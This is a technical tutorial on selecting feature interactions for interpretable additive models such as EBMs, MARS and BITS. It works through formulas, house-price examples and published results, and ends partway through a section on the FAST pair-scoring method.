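# Choosing feature interactions for transparent additive models

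## What an interaction term adds to an additive model

An additive model makes a prediction by adding up separate terms. In the simplest version, each term depends on one input, so a person can plot each term and see exactly what every input contributed. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced the general form in 1986. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted it, mainly for decisions that someone must be able to check, such as medical triage or lending.

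A plain sum cannot represent inputs that act jointly. Kuhn and Johnson's *Detecting Interaction Effects* gives the example of water and fertilizer on a corn field. Fertilizer without water yields no corn, and the two together yield more than the sum of their separate effects. To represent this, the model needs an extra term for the pair, and a person or an algorithm has to decide which pairs get one.

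### The sum and its scale

Write y for the outcome and x₁, x₂ and so on for the inputs, or features. The standard form is

$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here E[y] is the expected outcome for a case with those feature values, b is a constant, and each f_j is a function of one feature, called that feature's main effect. An f_j can be a straight line, a smooth curve or a step function. Ordinary linear and logistic regression are the special cases in which every f_j is a straight line.

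The link function, g, sets the scale on which the terms add up. For a quantity such as a price, modellers usually use the identity link, which leaves the scale unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, they usually use the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), or log odds. Any real value of the log odds corresponds to a probability between zero and one, so no sum of terms can produce a probability outside that range.

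Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a model of this kind to 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features each, to predict who would die. Each term returns a risk score in log odds, and the model adds these scores together. Age contributes about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 for those aged 85 and over. The researchers centred every term to average zero over the training patients, so the constant represents the baseline risk. A baseline of one death in ten corresponds to a total score of about −2.2. One extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7 whatever the patient's starting risk, but the change in probability depends on that risk. An extra point raises a 12% risk to 27%, but a 98.2% risk only to 99.3%.

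Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, extended the sum with terms for a selected set S of feature pairs:

$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k) \in S} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

GA2M stands for generalized additive model plus interactions. Its most widely used version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds each term from many shallow decision trees. According to the documentation for InterpretML, the software package that distributes the EBM, each finished term works as a lookup table. To make a prediction, the program looks up one number per term, adds the numbers and applies the inverse of the link function to the total.

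### What counts as an interaction

Molnar, in *Feature Interaction*, gives two small tables of predicted house prices that differ in a single cell.

| Location | Size | Without interaction | With interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 |

In the left-hand price column, a big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in either location, and a good location adds 50,000 at either size. A constant of 150,000 plus these two main effects reproduces all four prices. In the right-hand column, a big house costs 200,000 more than a small one in a good location but still only 100,000 more in a bad one. A constant and main effects cannot reproduce these prices, because they give size the same effect in both locations. The model also needs an interaction term that adds 100,000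 only for houses that are both big and well located.

Two features interact if changing one of them changes the prediction by an amount that depends on the value of the other. *Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) also states that if x_j and x_k do not interact, the function is the sum of two parts, one that does not involve x_j and one that does not involve x_k. Three features interact only if their effect cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of the three.

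Two features can appear in the same term of a formula without interacting. In Lou and colleagues' example, log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃, the features x₁ and x₃ share a logarithm but do not interact, because log(x₁²x₃) equals 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃) for positive values. Only x₂ and x₃ interact. Features can also interact without being multiplied, as in sin(x₁ + x₂). Correlated features do not necessarily interact either. Big houses may cluster in good locations without size and location interacting, because an interaction concerns how features relate to the outcome, not to each other.

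Whether an interaction exists also depends on the scale, so the link function matters before the search for pairs begins. The left-hand price column is additive in money but not in ratios. A big house costs 1.5 times as much as a small one in the good location and 1.67 times as much in the bad one, so a model of log prices would need an interaction term that a model of prices doesn't. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates the opposite case, with an outcome that is the exponential of x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The interaction is significant in a regression on the raw outcome but not in the same regression on its logarithm (coefficient −0.018, p = 0.57).

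Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Even the interaction in the right-hand price column is removable, because relabeling its four prices 0, 1, 2 and 3 in ascending order makes the effects additive. But people don't think about house prices on that scale, and Berrington de González and Cox hold that interpretability should take priority over additivity. Other interactions cannot be removed. If a treatment helps men on average and harms women, no rescaling of the outcome will make its effect the same for both.

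### One coefficient or a whole surface

Modellers have two common ways of writing an interaction into the sum. The older one is a product term: multiply the two features and give the result a single coefficient,

$$g(E[y]) = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + c \, x_1 x_2$$

The slope of x₁ is then w₁ + c·x₂, so a single number, c, determines how fast the effect of x₁ changes as x₂ grows. For two yes-or-no features, c is enough to describe any interaction between them. If we code big and good as 1 and small and bad as 0, c is the extra 100,000 in the right-hand price column.

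A product term assumes that the slope of one feature changes at a constant rate as the other increases, which is a strong assumption for features with many values. Friedman tests his method on a function that includes the part 4 sin(πx₁)cos(πx₂), with both features spread evenly around zero. This interaction is strong, but the best coefficient for x₁x₂ is zero. The interaction has the same value at x₂ and −x₂ while the product changes sign, so the positive and negative contributions cancel. An analyst who tried only the product term would wrongly conclude that the two features do not interact.

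A pair surface is a free-form function f_jk of both features, which software displays as a heat map with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. In the pneumonia model, the heat map for age and cancer shows that risk rises with age among patients without cancer, as expected. Among patients with cancer, risk is highest for the youngest and declines for those who get cancer later in life. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

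This freedom makes the terms harder to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that EBMs and similar models often learn surfaces too irregular for a practitioner to check against domain knowledge. As a compromise, he proposes restricting every pair term to a single smooth hill or valley, described by its centre, height, tilt and widths. A product term is even easier to read when it fits the data.

### How much the pairs improve accuracy

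The gain varies enormously from one dataset to another. Koike ran EBMs with and without pair terms on six datasets. On bicycle rentals the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) fell from 99.8 to 49.4 once the model had pairs, presumably because the hour of the day matters differently on working days and at weekends. On the Adult census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, the AUC went from 0.928 to 0.929. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.)

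In 2013, Lou and colleagues found the same spread in benefits. Adding pairs cut the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6% on a letter-recognition task, but only from 28.8% to 28.2% on a physics task. Across their five regression datasets, the model with pairs averaged 84% of the error of the model without them. Random forests, an unrestricted method, averaged 83%.

A pair of features can be interesting even if it adds little accuracy. In the pneumonia study, all the pairs together raised the AUC only from 0.854 to 0.857, but they included the interaction between age and cancer.

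### Why somebody has to choose

A modeler could include every pair of features instead of choosing among them. A model with p features has p(p − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the number of possible triples grows even faster with p.

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

The pneumonia data has 46 features and therefore 1,035 possible pairs, of which Caruana and colleagues kept ten. Their second study, on hospital readmission, had 3,956 features and about 7.8 million possible pairs. The finished model has 4,456 terms, enough for one per feature and 500 pairs.

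The reasons for such cuts include computing time and the amount of data. Lou and colleagues divide each continuous feature into 256 intervals, so a single surface over two of them has 65,536 cells, more than the number of rows in nine of their ten datasets. They therefore keep each surface coarse by building it from shallow tree-like pieces that make only a few splits at a time. Even so, each additional surface increases the risk of fitting noise.

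The remaining reason to keep interaction terms few is that every term gives the reader one more graph to inspect, and people soon reach their limit. For a figure of an EBM trained on the Titanic passenger list, Koike cut the number of pairs to half the number of features, a tenth of the software's default, and still found the plots hard to take in as a whole.

Most work therefore limits interactions to pairs of features. Friedman warns that this can mislead when there is a real three-way effect, because the shape of a pair's joint effect then depends on a third feature that the heat map does not show.

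### Faithful to what?

Advocates of additive models often describe them as faithful explanations, and the phrase covers three different claims.

The most modest claim for an additive model is that its explanation is faithful to the model itself. *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) defines a glass-box model as one that a collection of simple plots describes completely. An additive model meets that definition by construction. Its graphs describe exactly how it computes a prediction, as *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, 2022) points out. This is true even if the feature pairs were poorly chosen.

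When an additive model stands in for a more flexible one, such as a neural network or a random forest, faithfulness means agreement with that reference model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes one common measure, the average gap between the model's predictions and those implied by the explanation. An analyst can test this agreement directly because the reference model returns a prediction for any input.

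The most ambitious claim is that the terms reflect the process behind the data. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, call this data fidelity and show that accuracy does not guarantee it. They fitted several additive models, none with pair terms, to records of criminal defendants in Florida. Two of the models had similar accuracy, but one had a strong effect of race on predicted reoffending and the other had none. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, therefore urge caution about reading graphs of a model's terms as descriptions of the real world.

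The choice of pairs affects agreement with both a reference model and the process, as the house prices show. Suppose the right-hand column gives the true prices, there are equally many houses of each kind, and the analyst leaves the pair out. The best-fitting sum then predicts 375,000, 225,000, 275,000 and 125,000, reading down the table. Its graph for size shows a premium of 150,000 everywhere, which describes the model exactly but is wrong by 50,000 in both locations. If the analyst instead includes a pair that does not belong, the heat map accurately displays a pattern the model uses that does not exist in reality.

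The phrase "the process behind the data" also needs care. The pneumonia model gives patients with asthma a lower risk of death. This pattern was real in the records because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked. But the graph is dangerously wrong as a guide to what asthma does to a patient who stays at home, and better selection of feature pairs would not have fixed that.

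### The order of work

In most selection procedures, the analyst first fits the main effects and subtracts their prediction from the outcome. This leaves the residual, the part that no single-feature term has explained. The analyst then scores each candidate pair, usually by estimating how much of the residual that pair could account for. FAST, the method of Lou and colleagues, computes this score from a crude fit with four quadrants per pair.

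Only the best-scoring pairs then enter the model, up to a set number. Caruana and colleagues chose that number by cross-validation, which means they tried several numbers of pairs and kept the one that gave the best predictions on data held back from the fitting.

In its ideal form, Lou and colleagues' algorithm adds one pair, refits the entire model, rescores all the remaining pairs and repeats until accuracy stops improving. This is too slow for large datasets, so in practice they rank the pairs once, freeze the main effects and fit the chosen pair terms to the residual. Van Ness and colleagues also freeze the main effects, but they do it to avoid purification, which moves single-feature effects out of the pair terms.

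Checking a selection means testing whether the chosen pairs really interact and whether any important pairs scored too low to be included. A pair can score well only because one of its features is correlated with a feature in a pair that does interact.

Reading the model makes sense only after that, and how to read it depends on its size. Caruana and colleagues would show an expert all 56 terms of the pneumonia model in a scrollable list. The readmission model had far too many terms for that, so they read it one patient at a time, starting with the six terms that raised that patient's risk the most.

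## Deciding which terms may compete

Every selection procedure chooses from a candidate set that the analyst or the software fixes before scoring anything. A pair outside that set cannot enter the model, however strong its effect. In *Composite Feature Selection Using Deep Ensembles*, Imrie, Norcliffe and colleagues (2022) criticise the established methods for selecting groups of features because the user has to supply the groups and the method can only accept or reject them. Their alternative trains several small networks together, and each network learns which features to use. The user no longer lists the groups but still decides how many there can be, and the model still has to add their contributions.

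A candidate interaction is defined by its functional form as well as its pair of features. If one analyst includes age and blood pressure as a product with a single coefficient and another includes them as a free surface, the second may find an interaction that the first misses. If a pair is absent from the finished model, that is therefore weak evidence against an interaction until the reader knows whether the pair was a candidate and in what form.

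### A pattern that products miss

Take two independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and suppose the outcome is exactly

$$y = \left(x_1^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)\left(x_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

The outcome is 4/9 at the four corners of the square, 1/9 at its centre and −2/9 at the midpoint of each side. Over this range x² averages 1/3, so each bracket averages zero. For any fixed x₁, y therefore averages zero over x₂, and the same holds with the features swapped. This is a pure interaction, meaning that neither feature shows any effect when examined alone.

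Now correlate y with the product x₁x₂. The product averages zero, so the covariance is just the average of x₁x₂y, and independence lets us split that average in two:

$$E[x_1 x_2\, y] = E\left[x_1^3 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_1\right] \cdot E\left[x_2^3 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_2\right] = 0$$

Each factor is zero because the feature's negative values cancel the positive ones. The correlation is exactly zero, so more data will not help an analyst who screens pairs by their products.

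Other forms of pair term can explain more of the variance of y. The table gives the largest share that each form can explain when the model also includes free-form main effects.

| Pair term | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Product, x₁x₂ | 0% |
| Sum or difference of x₁ and x₂ | 0% |
| Absolute difference of x₁ and x₂ | 5% |
| Four products of hinge functions that bend at zero | 88% |
| Product of squares, x₁²x₂² | 100% |
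| Free pair surface | close to 100% |

The range of the data matters too. If both features ran from 0 to 1, x² would rise steadily with x, and the plain product would explain 88% of the same function.

### From products to surfaces

Smith and Sasaki (1979), in *Decreasing Multicollinearity*, point out that the product is one of infinitely many functions that could represent an interaction. They suggest that researchers favour it because it is easy to calculate and at least somewhat sensitive to interactions of many shapes. The product fails in the example above only because that example is symmetric about zero.

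The simplest extension is to add higher powers, such as x₁²x₂, x₁x₂² and x₁²x₂². The term x₁x₂² would detect Friedman's sine-and-cosine interaction, which the plain product also misses. But four forms per pair would turn the 1,035 pairs in the pneumonia data into 4,140 candidates. Higher powers also magnify extreme values, so a few unusual cases can determine a coefficient.

A hinge function, max(0, x − t), is zero up to a threshold t and then rises in a straight line. The product of two hinges is zero unless both features exceed their thresholds, so it suits an effect that appears only when both are high, such as harm from a drug that occurs only in older patients and only above a certain dose. Mirror-image hinges, max(0, t − x), cover the low values. Hinges also lengthen the list of candidate terms. With ten possible thresholds per feature and both directions, each pair of features has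 400 hinge products.

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, builds four terms for each selected pair: the product, the sum, the difference and the absolute difference. Two linear main effects can already represent the sum or the difference, so these two terms are not interactions and can only save space by replacing two terms with one. The absolute difference is an interaction, and it fits outcomes that depend on how far apart two measurements are. Krishnamoorthy selects pairs using a score computed on a coarse grid of the two features. Such a score can respond to shapes that none of the four terms can represent, so a selected pair could still contribute very little.

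Koike's BAM is more flexible than these fixed formulas but less flexible than a free surface, because each term is a single hill or valley. Each term has roughly elliptical contours and needs only eight numbers, four of which are widths, so the slopes on opposite sides can differ. Any pair of features may compete. Each of a term's two slots starts with a weighted mix of all the features, and training shifts the weight until one feature remains. If both slots end up with the same feature, the term becomes a main effect.

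On the Titanic data, Koike shows a model with three such terms. One raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, another lowers it for adults in the lower class, and the last raises it further for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. A version with 15 terms ranked passengers about as well as an EBM with pairs (AUC 0.869 against 0.865). On bicycle rentals it had an error of 66.0, achieving about two-thirds of the improvement that pairs bring to an EBM. On California house prices its error was 0.589, against 0.550 for an EBM without any pairs, so the simple shape can lose more accuracy than the pairs add.

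Some interaction terms are linear in one feature and flexible in the other. In *Additive interaction modelling using I-priors* (2020), combining a straight line in x₁ with a straight line in x₂ gives the ordinary product. Replacing the straight line in x₂ with a smooth curve h(x₂) gives x₁·h(x₂), a varying-coefficient term. The effect of x₁ is then a straight line at every value of x₂, but its slope can be any smooth function of x₂.

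Smooth curves in both features give a full surface. *Adding structure to generalized additive models, with applications in ecology* (2025) sets out the construction, known as a tensor product. The modeller writes each feature's curve as a weighted sum of simple basis curves, multiplies every basis curve for x₁ by every one for x₂, and gives each product its own weight:

$$f_{12}(x_1, x_2) = \sum_k \sum_l \beta_{kl}\, b_k(x_1)\, c_l(x_2)$$

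With ten basis curves per feature, each pair needs 100 weights. Including every pair in the pneumonia data would take 103,500 weights, about seven per patient. A penalty on wiggliness in each direction restrains the surface, but the modeler still has to choose pairs. *Additive Higher-Order Factorization Machines* (2022) lists scale invariance as one advantage of these surfaces, meaning that the fit is the same whether a feature is measured in grams or kilograms.

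### Where zero lies

Moving a feature's zero point only relabels one axis of a free surface. For a product it can change which effects an analyst finds.

Suppose two independent features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. Afshartous and Preston (2011), in *Key Results of Interaction Models With Centering*, give a formula for the covariance between a product and one of its features when both features have symmetric distributions:

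$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1 x_2,\, x_1) = \sigma_1^2 \mu_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(x_1, x_2)\,\mu_1$$

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two means and σ₁² is the variance of x₁. The features are independent, so the covariance is 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/24. The product has variance 7/144, which makes the correlation √(3/7), or about 0.65. If the outcome were x₁, with no interaction, the product x₁x₂ would still correlate 0.65 with it and look like a strong candidate.

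Centring means subtracting each feature's mean before multiplying. Both parts of the formula contain a mean, so both become zero, and (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) has zero correlation with x₁. Some correlation can remain after centring when the features are skewed and also correlated with each other.

Centring matters when an analyst scores product terms one at a time against the raw outcome. In an ordinary regression that already contains both main effects, it changes neither the fit nor the estimate and standard error of the interaction. *Mean-Centering Does Not Alleviate Collinearity Problems in Moderated Multiple Regression Models* says of centring, "It does not hurt, but it does not help, not one iota." The paper also denies that centring reduces rounding error, which was one reason Smith and Sasaki had recommended it.

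Multiplying out the brackets shows why the fit stays the same. For any constants c and d,

$$(x_1 - c)(x_2 - d) = x_1 x_2 - d\,x_1 - c\,x_2 + cd$$

Shifting the zero points of x₁ and x₂ adds multiples of x₁ and x₂ and a constant to their product. If the model already has main effects and a constant, their coefficients adjust to offset these terms. The interaction coefficient stays the same, but the main-effect coefficients change in meaning. In the house-price table with the interaction, the interaction coefficient is 100,000 whether the features are coded as 0 and 1 or have 1/2 subtracted from both codes. With the 0 and 1 coding, the coefficient of size is also 100,000, which is the premium for a big house in a bad location. Subtracting 1/2 raises it to 150,000, which, as *Linear Model and Extensions* explains, is the average of the premiums in the two locations.

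Zero is often a poor reference point. In Afshartous and Preston's example, potassium excretion depends on blood potassium and on how fast the kidneys filter. Without centring, the coefficient for blood potassium applies to a patient whose kidneys filter nothing.

Hao and Zhang (2014), in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, show that even the sign of a main effect can depend on how a feature is coded. They count a squared feature as an interaction of the feature with itself, and their example is an outcome that contains (x₁ − 0.5)². The coefficient of the linear term is −1 if the analyst uses x₁ unchanged, 0 after subtracting 0.5, and +1 after subtracting 1, although all three equations describe the same process. Hao and Zhang therefore count a feature as important if it has a main effect or takes part in any interaction, a definition that does not depend on the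 coding.

If a model includes a product but drops its main effects, what it can represent depends on the units, because no term can absorb a shift in a feature's zero point. Suppose ice-cream sales equal 2 × temperature × hours of sunshine, with temperature in Celsius. In Fahrenheit, the same relationship is roughly 1.11 × temperature × hours − 35.6 × hours. A model with only the product cannot fit the Fahrenheit data exactly, because it has no separate term for hours. This is a standard argument for the hierarchy rule, which admits an interaction only if one or both of its features also have main effects.

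### Finding out which form an interaction needs

An analyst who has already fitted a flexible model can examine the shape of its interactions before choosing a form. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) sorts the interactions of a chosen feature, x₁, into three categories.

| Category | General form | Example | Suitable term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in x₁ | (x₁ − its mean) × h(x₂) | x₁ exp(x₂) | Varying-coefficient term, or a plain product if h is a straight line |
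| Product-separable | g(x₁) × h(x₂) | x₁²x₂ | Product of two transformed features |
| Non-separable | Neither of these | sin(πx₁x₂) | Pair surface |

Every linear interaction is also product-separable. The function (x₁² − 1/3)(x₂² − 1/3) is product-separable but not linear, so an analyst would transform both features before multiplying them.

To tell the categories apart, SAILS cuts the range of x₁ into intervals. For each case in an interval, it computes the model's prediction at both ends, holding the case's other features fixed. The change in prediction divided by the interval's width is that case's local slope. If x₁ interacted with nothing, every case in the interval would have the same slope, so any spread must come from interactions. SAILS therefore fits a small additive model in each interval to predict the slopes from the other features.

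The last step compares the curve for x₂ across the intervals. The interaction is linear in x₁ if the curve stays the same, and product-separable if it keeps its shape but stretches or shrinks. Heiß and colleagues measure how much of the variation a single curve explains, using the curves for linearity and their ratios to a reference value for separability. They suggest a threshold of 0.9 for both.

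They tested the method on known functions, with 1,000 cases per run and 30 runs. It sorted every type correctly when the features were independent and no interaction was above order two. For a feature correlated at about 0.85 with x₁, the separability measure could not be calculated. A single three-way term also made that measure less reliable, even for features outside the term. The method rarely labelled a complicated interaction as simple, so a high score is a good reason to use a simple term, but a low score may only reflect correlated features.

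Heiß and colleagues also applied SAILS to a boosted-tree model of hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco. Solar radiation interacted with all six other features, and none of these interactions reached 0.9 on either measure. The one with wind speed came closest, with 0.889 for separability. For temperature, the model predicts extra consumption when radiation and temperature are both low, plausibly for lighting and heating, and when both are high, plausibly for cooling. A product of the two centred features is also positive in both cases, so it might well detect this interaction, but it would misrepresent its shape.

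### Capping the number of features per term

The usual cap of two features per term rules out every effect that needs three at once, and a cap of three rules out those that need four. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) notes that a three-way interaction implies an interaction within each of its pairs, but a cap of two can still miss the whole effect. In x₁x₂x₃, with independent features spread evenly around zero, the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ reverses when x₃ changes sign. This effect averages to zero over x₃, so the best pair surfaces are flat and pair scores miss the pattern.

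It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Heiß and colleagues defend their restriction to pairs by arguing that functions of many features often need no terms beyond order two. Krishnamoorthy, whose method also stops at pairs, reports that it performs worse on datasets that require higher-order terms.

InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* tests three-way terms on the Adult census data. Log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, was 0.2723 with main effects alone, 0.2718 with ten pairs added and 0.2715 with ten triples added as well. Both gains are tiny, but the triples are harder to inspect because the software leaves them out of its graphs of the whole model and shows their contributions only for individual predictions.

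### Adding and barring pairs by hand

The user can also give the same software a list of pairs or triples to replace its automatic selection. An expert can use this to include a joint effect that earlier research has established, even if it would score poorly in a small dataset. Smith and Sasaki argue that researchers are fortunate if a theory clearly predicts that an interaction exists, and that theory seldom predicts the interaction's form. Prior knowledge is therefore more useful for choosing pairs than for choosing formulas, which favours a flexible term for a pair chosen this way when there are enough data to fit one.

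Ratios are an exception, because people in many fields already know which quantity to divide by which. Pinchuk (2026), in *Intra-tree Column Subsampling Hinders XGBoost Learning of Ratio-like Interactions*, simulated two measurements that share a large common factor, with an outcome that depends only on how they differ. Taking their ratio cancels the common factor. Pinchuk trained XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, on these measurements and 120 irrelevant features. Its PR-AUC, a ranking score suited to rare outcomes, rose from 0.168 with the two raw measurements to 0.238 when the logarithm of their ratio was added. A random ranking would score 0.05. In a second simulation, based on counts, the ratio raised the score only from 0.195 to 0.197. Pinchuk still advises including any ratio known to matter, since a flexible model may fail to construct it.

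An additive model can represent the log ratio of two features a and b exactly without a pair term, because log(a/b) equals log a − log b. However, the two main effects cannot represent a risk that peaks at a middle value of the ratio. Adding the ratio as a feature lets the model represent that peak with one curve, which is easier to read than a heat map of a and b.

Barring a pair makes sense when an expert has reason to think that any pattern in it would be an artefact. For example, one feature may be a recalculation of the other, or large parts of the surface may have almost no cases. Disliking a pattern is a poorer reason, because a real joint effect stays in the data after the analyst bars the pair. The main effects then absorb part of it and become misleading, as in the house-price example.

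## Scoring candidates one at a time on the residuals

Greedy forward selection is the simplest automatic way to choose interactions from a fixed candidate set. It scores every candidate, adds the one with the best score, refits the model and repeats. The score should measure how much a candidate would improve the current model, which can differ greatly from how well it predicts the outcome on its own.

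### The drop in squared error

Suppose the candidates are product terms and the analyst measures error by the sum of the squared residuals. Write r for the residuals of the current model, one per case, and c for the values of a candidate. The terms already in the model may account for part of c, so the analyst predicts c from them by least squares and keeps only the remainder, z. The candidate's score is

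$$\frac{(r \cdot z)^2}{z \cdot z}$$

where r·z means multiplying r and z case by case and adding up the results. This is exactly how far the squared error falls if the analyst adds the candidate and refits every coefficient. To see why, add b times z to the prediction. The squared error becomes

$$r \cdot r - 2b\,(r \cdot z) + b^2\,(z \cdot z)$$

which is smallest when b = (r·z)/(z·z). Substituting that value gives a drop equal to the score.

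In the house-price example with the interaction, the best sum of main effects is off by 25,000 on each price. The candidate to score is the product of big and good, each coded 0 or 1.

| House | Residual r (thousands) | Product c | Remainder z |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, big | +25 | 1 | +1/4 |
| good, small | −25 | 0 | −1/4 |
| bad, big | −25 | 0 | −1/4 |
| bad, small | +25 | 0 | +1/4 |

Here r·z is 25 and z·z is 1/4, so the score is 2,500, which is the entire squared error of the four residuals. The best b is 100, which recovers the extra 100,000 for a big house in a good location.

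A common shortcut is to correlate each candidate with the residual without first removing the part of the candidate that the current model's terms can explain. *Boosting interaction tree stumps for modeling interactions* (Lau, Schikowski and Schwender, 2025) reports that a method called sprinter ranks pairs this way after fitting the main effects. The score's numerator stays the same, because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every term in the model, but its denominator grows. In the house example, the denominator rises from 1/4 to 3/4, and the score falls from 2,500 to 833. The shortcut therefore never overrates a candidate, but it can underrate one that overlaps with the main effects. Centring big and good before multiplying them removes the problem in this example, because (big − 1/2)(good − 1/2) equals z.

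Each added interaction changes the residuals, so the analyst has to recompute the scores after every addition. If two candidates account for the same part of the residuals, both score well at first, but the second one's score drops sharply once the first is in the model. An analyst who ranked the candidates only once, at the start, would miss this overlap.

A high rank alone is weak evidence that a pair interacts. If none of the 1,035 pairs in the pneumonia data had any effect, one would still rank first, and its score would be about 12 times the average if the candidates were roughly independent. Greedy selection also never removes a term, even if later additions make it unnecessary.

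### Growing products from terms already in the model

Scoring every product takes a lot of computation when each feature's effect can bend at many thresholds. MARS, which Friedman (1990) introduced in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines*, avoids most of this work by building products only from terms it has already chosen. He designed it for datasets of about 50 to 1,000 cases and 3 to 20 features.

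MARS begins with a constant. At each step it considers every term in the model as a possible parent, every feature that the parent does not already contain, and every observed value of that feature as a threshold t. For each combination it tries adding two terms, the parent multiplied by max(0, x − t) and the parent multiplied by max(0, t − x). It refits all the coefficients by least squares each time and keeps the pair with the lowest error. The new terms are main effects if the parent is the constant, and interactions if the parent is a hinge in another feature.

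MARS keeps the parent in the model and can use it again, whereas an ordinary decision tree replaces a region with two smaller ones whenever it splits. Friedman notes that this replacement prevents the tree from producing an additive model in more than one feature. MARS can produce one by repeatedly using the constant as the parent.

The restriction on parents greatly reduces the computation. With 20 features and 1,000 distinct values of each, the first step has 20,000 combinations of feature and threshold. A search over all hinge products of two features would have 190 million combinations of thresholds, not counting the hinges' directions.

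The drawback of this shortcut is that a product of hinges in x₁ and x₂ can enter the model only after a hinge in one of them. Friedman defends it by arguing that when an outcome depends on several features jointly, its best additive approximation is rarely flat, so a hinge in one of those features will usually enter the model and can then serve as a parent.

The exception is a pure interaction, such as (x₁² − 1/3)(x₂² − 1/3) from the previous section, where no hinge in either feature reduces the error, apart from chance patterns in the sample. MARS could still find the interaction, because it is designed to add more terms than it needs and may add a hinge in x₁ that doesn't reduce the error, but this takes some luck with 20 features to choose from.

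After this growth phase, MARS deletes terms one at a time, always choosing the term whose removal worsens the fit least, and keeps the best model in the resulting sequence. It can delete any term except the constant, so it may remove a parent term but keep a product built from it. The final model therefore need not obey the hierarchy rule.

### Searching for longer products

Lau and colleagues developed their method, BITS, for genetic data, where a disease may depend on three or more variants together. BITS considers products of several features as candidates from the start. It also includes reversed features, so a single product can represent "variant A present and variant B absent". Reversing a yes-or-no feature means swapping 0 and 1.

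BITS uses boosting, which builds a model from many small corrections. In each round, it finds the one feature or product of features that best predicts the current residuals in a straight-line fit. The term with the lowest squared error in such a fit also has the highest absolute correlation with the residuals. A penalty on each additional feature keeps BITS from selecting long products for tiny improvements in fit. BITS then adds a fraction of the fitted correction to the model. After the last round, it prunes the collected terms with a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.

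Unlike most methods in this section, BITS does not fit the main effects first, so it can select a product of features that do not interact. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent yes-or-no features, each equal to 1 half the time, and the outcome is x₁ + x₂. Either feature alone explains half of the variance, but their product explains two thirds, so BITS selects the product in the first round. To correct for this, whenever BITS selects a product, it also fits the product's parts as separate terms and keeps those instead if they score better, as they do here by explaining all of the variance.

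The number of candidates determines how BITS searches. With 50 features and products of up to three of them, there are 161,800 possible terms, and BITS can consider them all. It speeds up this search by scaling every feature to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying a term by another feature then cannot increase its values, which sets an upper bound on the score of any longer product that contains the term. If the bound is below the best score so far, BITS discards all those longer products without computing them.

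With 1,000 features there are more than 1.3 billion terms, too many for a complete search, so BITS mixes greedy and exhaustive search:

1. It scores every feature singly.
2. It takes the best one and scores every pair that contains it.
3. It takes the best term that it has not yet extended, whether a single feature or a pair, and scores every product with one more feature.
4. It repeats the third step until it has scored a set number of terms or run out of them.

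A purely greedy search would move from the best feature to its best pair and then to that pair's best triple. BITS can go back and extend the second-best feature if the best feature's pairs look less promising. Given enough time, it would score every candidate.

In practice the search may cover very few of the possible terms. Lau and colleagues applied BITS to a drug-discovery dataset with 100,000 yes-or-no features, half of them artificial noise, and more than 10¹⁵ possible terms. They limited each round to 2.4 million scores. Extending one term takes almost 200,000 scores, counting reversed features, so each round could extend only about a dozen terms. The AUC on the test data was 0.895, close to the 0.901 that random forests reached using 155 features Lau and colleagues had selected beforehand. BITS predicted well, but this doesn't establish that it found the important products, because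 it would almost certainly not have scored a pure interaction between two of the 100,000 features.

Their simulations provide better evidence on that question because the true terms are known. With 1,000 cases and as much noise as signal, BITS had a lower share of false terms than two other methods in nearly every comparison. But the simulations had about 50 features and used the complete search, so they did not test the hybrid version.

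### Four quadrants per pair

FAST, which the EBM uses to choose interactions, can score every pair of features even when there are many, because it needs little computation for each pair. Lou and colleagues first fit the main effects as well as they can and compute the residuals. For each pair, FAST then makes one cut on each feature, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the residual in each quadrant by its mean. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one with the lowest squared error.

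Let T_q be the sum of the residuals in quadrant q and n_q the number of cases there. The four means reduce the squared error by

$$\sum_{q=1}^{4} \frac{T_q^2}{n_q}$$

Each part of this sum is the greedy score (r·z)²/(z·z) for a term that equals 1 inside the quadrant and 0 outside it. The quadrants do not overlap, so the four scores add up.

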